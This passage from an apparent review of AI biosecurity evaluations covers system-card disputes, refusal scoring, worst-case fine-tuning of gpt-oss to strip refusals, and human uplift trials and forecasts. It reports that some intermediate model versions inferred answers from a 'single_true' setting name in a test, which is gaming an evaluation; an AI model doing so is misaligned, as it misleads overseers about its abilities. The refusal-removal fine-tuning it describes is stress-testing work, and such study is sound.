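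A similar dispute arose in June 2025 over o3-pro, a setting of o3 that uses more computation on each question. OpenAI released it without a separate report. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that a system card is supposed to cover the whole system, not only the model. He thought OpenAI should have said so if it considered a full assessment unnecessary. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's scores on the charts.

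OpenAI explained its reasoning more clearly two months later, in its GPT-5 report. GPT-5 also had a "pro" setting, which uses more computing power to work on an answer in parallel. For most safety tests, OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as good enough and didn't repeat the tests on the pro version. It made an exception for biology, because parallel computing could raise some scores and GPT-5 was already near the High threshold. The same argument would have applied to o3-pro, since OpenAI considered o3 close to the threshold too. OpenAI may have tested o3-pro privately, but outsiders couldn't tell.

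Wallace and colleagues had many copies of a model answer each question on the tacit-knowledge test and took the most common answer. Adding more copies did not improve the score. This gives some support to the view that a "pro" setting needs no separate report, but it is only one test of one way to use extra computing, and voting can't help when most of the copies make the same mistake.

### Worst-case tests of an open-weight model

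Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a test of the released version may reveal little about the versions people eventually use. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the worst case. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it to do better at biology with the help of web browsing.

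The modified model scored much higher on several tests, partly because it no longer refused. It beat a non-refusing version of o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It still scored below human experts at troubleshooting procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

SecureBio took part in a second set of measurements using four of its own tests. On average the modified model scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The outside tests therefore gave a slightly less reassuring comparison with o3 than OpenAI's internal ones.

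OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from open models that people could already download. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't given the other open models the same extra training, so those models could probably have scored higher. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because the gap between gpt-oss and the other models was probably smaller than measured.

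The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence. It shows that gpt-oss was below the High threshold only if o3 was too, and critics had disputed that o3 was. Greenblatt guessed about a 25% chance that gpt-oss had reached the threshold and a 35% chance that o3 had. He still tentatively supported releasing gpt-oss.

OpenAI also asked outside safety experts to comment on its method, and adopted some of their recommendations. Greenblatt thought this was good practice and that OpenAI had chosen reasonable people. He supposed that the experts were mostly satisfied with the tests by the end, but he couldn't tell whether they agreed with the conclusions OpenAI drew. He thought the elicitation was reasonable for a low-to-moderate effort, and that the tests didn't rule out the High level.

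### Effort, refusals and tools in OpenAI's 2026 reports

OpenAI's 2026 reports contain more about elicitation, especially effort, than the spring 2025 reports, none of which gave full details. In the GPT-5.6 report, published in July, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes as the model uses more effort. If a curve is still rising at the highest setting, the model might do better with more effort than OpenAI allowed, which is less likely if the curve is flat.

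OpenAI's descriptions of these scores can still confuse readers. In July, it wrote that its results "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompting or further training might bring out more. In an August update to the same models, it wrote that it ran capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound". Both can be true, because tests at maximum effort show the most that raising effort alone can achieve. But a reader who saw only the August sentence might think OpenAI had measured the most the model could do by any means.

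Refusals have become a bigger problem as companies train models to decline more biology questions. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. The last column below gives estimates of OpenAI's results under SecureBio's rule, assuming refusals earned no marks in the first score.

| Test | Warning level | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | Refusals left out (estimate) |
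|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% |

Whether refusals count as right or wrong affects only the tacit-knowledge test, on which Astra scores below the warning level if they count as wrong and above it if they count as right. That test has 60 questions, so the scores imply that Astra refused 16 and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly. Counting refusals as right is cautious, but it can make a model look more capable just because it refuses more. OpenAI warned readers about this and attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to the model's safety training.

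For the upper threshold, OpenAI tested a version of Astra that doesn't refuse. It also reported the ordinary version's scores on two new prediction tests. The ordinary version scored higher on one (0.40 against 0.35) and lower on the other (0.42 against 0.45). All four scores were well below the warning levels, so refusals did not keep the model below them on these tests.

OpenAI also lists the tools for most of the upper-threshold tests, which lets outsiders notice when conditions change. One of these tests asks a model to predict laboratory measurements for variants of a protein used in gene therapy. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, 0.528 and 0.529, but OpenAI's descriptions of the test differed. In July it described 1,000 sequences to predict on a computer with a graphics processor, and in September 1,100 sequences on a computer with only an ordinary processor. If the conditions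 changed, Astra may have matched the older model's score with weaker equipment.

In another test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked it out from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". The clue made guessing easier, because a random guess is right 20% of the time if the guesser knows there is one right answer, and otherwise there are 31 possible selections. OpenAI reported a score of 0% for Astra and retired the test.

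An outside tester's scores can also shift between reports. One of SecureBio's tests measures how well a model can rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. In SecureBio's July report, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance. In September, OpenAI quoted SecureBio's figure for Sol as 69% on the six tasks that Astra had also attempted. Astra's non-refusing version reached 83%, a gain of 14 points, but comparing it with the July figure would show a gain of only 1 point.

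Prompting remains the least documented part of the tests. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 report that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including prompting, but for the four novice tests it did not list the prompts or say which methods worked best. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, it named the effort setting, gave the number of runs and, for the agent tasks, identified the software and tools. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio kept control of its own method.

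## Human trials and expert forecasts of what the scores mean

Repeating a test can show that a model knows more virology than its developer reported, but not whether that knowledge would help anyone make a weapon. Most outside critics have argued that the companies understate the danger. Others think both the companies and these critics take written tests too seriously, because the hard parts of making a weapon happen in a laboratory.

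### The physical-bottleneck objection

While running the trial reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI's staff learned that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were already easy to find with an internet search. Because bioterrorism had nonetheless remained rare, they thought a lack of laboratory access or relevant training more likely held people back. If they were right, a model that explains published methods more clearly removes an obstacle that was stopping hardly anyone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the research, also treats biological knowledge as only one part of a longer chain.

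Ho and Berg described the physical obstacles that sceptics cite and partly answered each one. The first is manual skill, which neither written tests nor paper-based trials measure. Ho and Berg replied that virologists discussing the risk from synthetic viruses call this skill important but not central. They added that much tacit knowledge isn't manual. Working out why an experiment failed, for example, depends partly on judgement, and a high VCT score is some evidence of that judgement.

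SecureBio staff later made a fuller version of this reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which ranked laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimated that basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, that following a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years. They accepted that this last skill is a real barrier but argued that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cited the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022. But those students had teachers and equipped laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of what someone could learn alone.

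The second obstacle is the laboratory. Virologists have pointed out that suitable facilities are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg answered that many people already have access to a laboratory, legally or not, and that a full one may not be necessary. But someone who already works in a laboratory usually isn't a novice, so the first point supports worrying about trained insiders more than it supports the novice threshold.

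The third obstacle is repeated physical testing, since a design that looks right on paper may not work. Ho and Berg accepted that the companies' tests miss this. They replied that physical trials are hard to run reliably and often, that demanding them might set the bar too high, and that the existing tests cover a decent part of the process. This reply is about who should bear the burden of proof, and it does not refute the sceptics' factual claim. Ho and Berg thought that only physical trials were likely to settle the question.

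Automation could eventually weaken all three objections. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discussed a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner noted that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

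### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published the first large human trial in January 2024. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The organisers randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use only the internet, and the rest to use GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25. Everyone completed five written research tasks from Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing which ones involved AI help.

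| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, which refused in about 10% of their conversations, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable. GPT-4 didn't make either group noticeably faster.

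None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, because a researcher who runs ten tests at 5% has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if there is no real effect. If OpenAI corrected for ten accuracy comparisons (five tasks for each of the two kinds of participant), each one had to pass at 0.5%.

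In a footnote, the company acknowledged that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. It didn't say whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his objection on that footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI was testing one obvious question, whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and he thought a simple test was the right one. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least eight out of ten, compared with one of the 25 without it.

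His main point is persuasive, but the other two are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If the experts with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better biologists, they would probably lead on every task. The gap of four to one is also too small to mean much. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that score anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

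Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that statistical significance depends heavily on the number of participants, so the same gains could have been significant in a larger trial. By a rough calculation, a single uncorrected test with 25 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. With a correction for ten tests, the gap would have to be nearly one standard deviation. Walsh also criticised the marking, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, however good they were.

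OpenAI had anticipated much of this. It wrote that ordinary significance rules guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. That concern was right, but the company still led with the result under the stricter rule. Neither side could determine whether a gain of 0.88 points out of ten was dangerous, because nobody had decided beforehand how large a gain would count as dangerous.

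RAND had published a trial of 15 three-person teams the same month. Teams with a chatbot didn't write significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. Partway through, RAND added a team with long experience with language models because others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. According to Walsh, the extra team scored almost twice as high as the teams it was compared with, and RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

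### The eight-week laboratory trial

Both of those trials were done on paper. The first laboratory studies that followed were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos that compared inexperienced people using an AI reasoning model with others using only the internet, but the pilot was too small to settle much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions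 in a working laboratory. Staff gave them objectives and safety training but no procedures, and participants had to work out which supplies to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The participants attempted five harmless tasks resembling parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks. The rates for individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

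| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people using only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four people using the models. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large hindrance to a substantial benefit.

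The group with models did better on most secondary measures. They did better at growing cells, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059), and succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). This result would also not be significant under the rule that Marcus disputed, since correcting for the four tasks that Hong and colleagues tested separately would require a p-value below about 0.013.

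They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with 95% of the probability between 0.74 and 2.62. The group with AI help also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Those steps follow one another and involve the same people, so the 21 results aren't independent.

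The trial's funders had an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded the work with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum promised that an "independent" board would review the findings before publication, but Hong and colleagues disclose that each funder had a representative on it. The funders had no authority over the design, and the organisers registered their plans in advance and kept the assessors from knowing which participants had used a model. Righetti, one of the two senior authors, had criticised OpenAI's o1-preview report for lacking this kind of evidence.

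### What the laboratory result can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. The result is strong evidence against an increase of that size, about 21 percentage points. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the model group's success rate would be about 17%, which is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%.

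The trial is weak evidence against a smaller effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A developer couldn't use it to show that a model gives novices no help. Anthropic's warning levels for its planning trial were uplifts of 2.8 and 5. The laboratory interval ends just below 2.8, although Anthropic compared scores on written plans and Hong and colleagues compared success rates.

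The participants probably didn't get all the help the models could give. They had four hours of training with them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help with troubleshooting. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the sceptics' view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

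The trial also weakens the sceptics' case. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although the organisers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. Nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks within 156 hours.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offered further evidence against the view that only a lack of manual skill held novices back. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method, choices anyone could make at a computer.

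The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given bad advice, so much of what looked like poor laboratory technique was a mistake made before the lab work began.

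The 41% is probably too high for an average novice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, against 18% with only the internet. This best-case estimate shows how much of the null result on this task could depend on the models' age. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, but they haven't shown that novices succeed more often with the newer models. In November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

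Newer evidence from written tests shows a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' ability. Anthropic's written trials with specialists, discussed earlier, also found gains, but they did not test bench work.

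Ho and Berg warned in 2025 that laboratory trials could overstate or understate uplift. A trial could overstate it if the task was too simple or the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. A trial could also understate uplift, because a real attacker might have far more time and determination than a paid volunteer.

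### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, what a high score would mean. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

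In a Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by early 2026, and superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

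The fivefold higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the risk had risen fivefold. A person who imagines such a score by early 2026 is also imagining that AI has advanced much faster than expected, so the estimate may reflect a general belief about fast progress as much as anything about troubleshooting virology experiments. Forecasters who misjudged the date of the result by more than five years may also have misjudged its consequences.

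The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4%, close to their starting estimate, if the models were also protected against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people who did not yet know the outcome of the eight-week trial, so the institute could check their forecasts against a laboratory result.

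| Median forecast of success on all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between groups is uncertain. When 65 of the participants learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

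Other estimates depend even more on judgement. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into expected deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates, and the author called for better underlying evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Because the question combines present and future risk, the result doesn't show how many were worried about current models.

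### Where the evidence conflicts

The two forecasting surveys are hard to reconcile. In the first, a high score on VCT, a written test, raised the estimated risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. In the second, Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a laboratory trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. That fivefold uplift raised the median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A laboratory trial is much closer to the danger than written questions are, so it should raise estimates more. The second panel also started at 0.3%, months after o3 had reached the VCT score described in the first survey. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, but the comparison suggests the first panel put too much weight on VCT.

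Some critics also relied on VCT scores. Greenblatt's guess of a 35% chance that o3 had crossed the novice threshold was based partly on its VCT score, and Ho and Berg thought VCT lent the danger "special credibility". The eight-week trial included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the companies had declared below the threshold in spring 2025, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to show was below it. The result makes a large benefit for the average novice unlikely, and it should lower an estimate like Greenblatt's. It doesn't settle whether the models crossed the threshold, because none of the policies defines the threshold by the average novice, and a trial of 153 people could hardly detect a model that made a difference to one person in a hundred.

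The result also gives the companies some support. But the trial began after they had published their verdicts, so it doesn't address the critics' complaint that the published evidence was inadequate at the time. The result is also only partly consistent with OpenAI's 2024 argument that models couldn't replace hands-on skill. Some novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, and companies can't rely on that for protection as the models improve.

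In a post for METR (2026), Righetti wrote that the trial cost $1.9 million, between his estimates of $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He therefore thought money was less of an obstacle than finding people who could run a trial. Timing was also a problem, because developers released four new frontier models while the trial was under way. He proposed running laboratory trials about every six months to check whether the quick written tests still predict anything, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

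His plan works only if a company can tighten its protections after release. OpenAI could do that with GPT-5 but not with gpt-oss, because anyone who had downloaded gpt-oss would still have a copy when the results came in.
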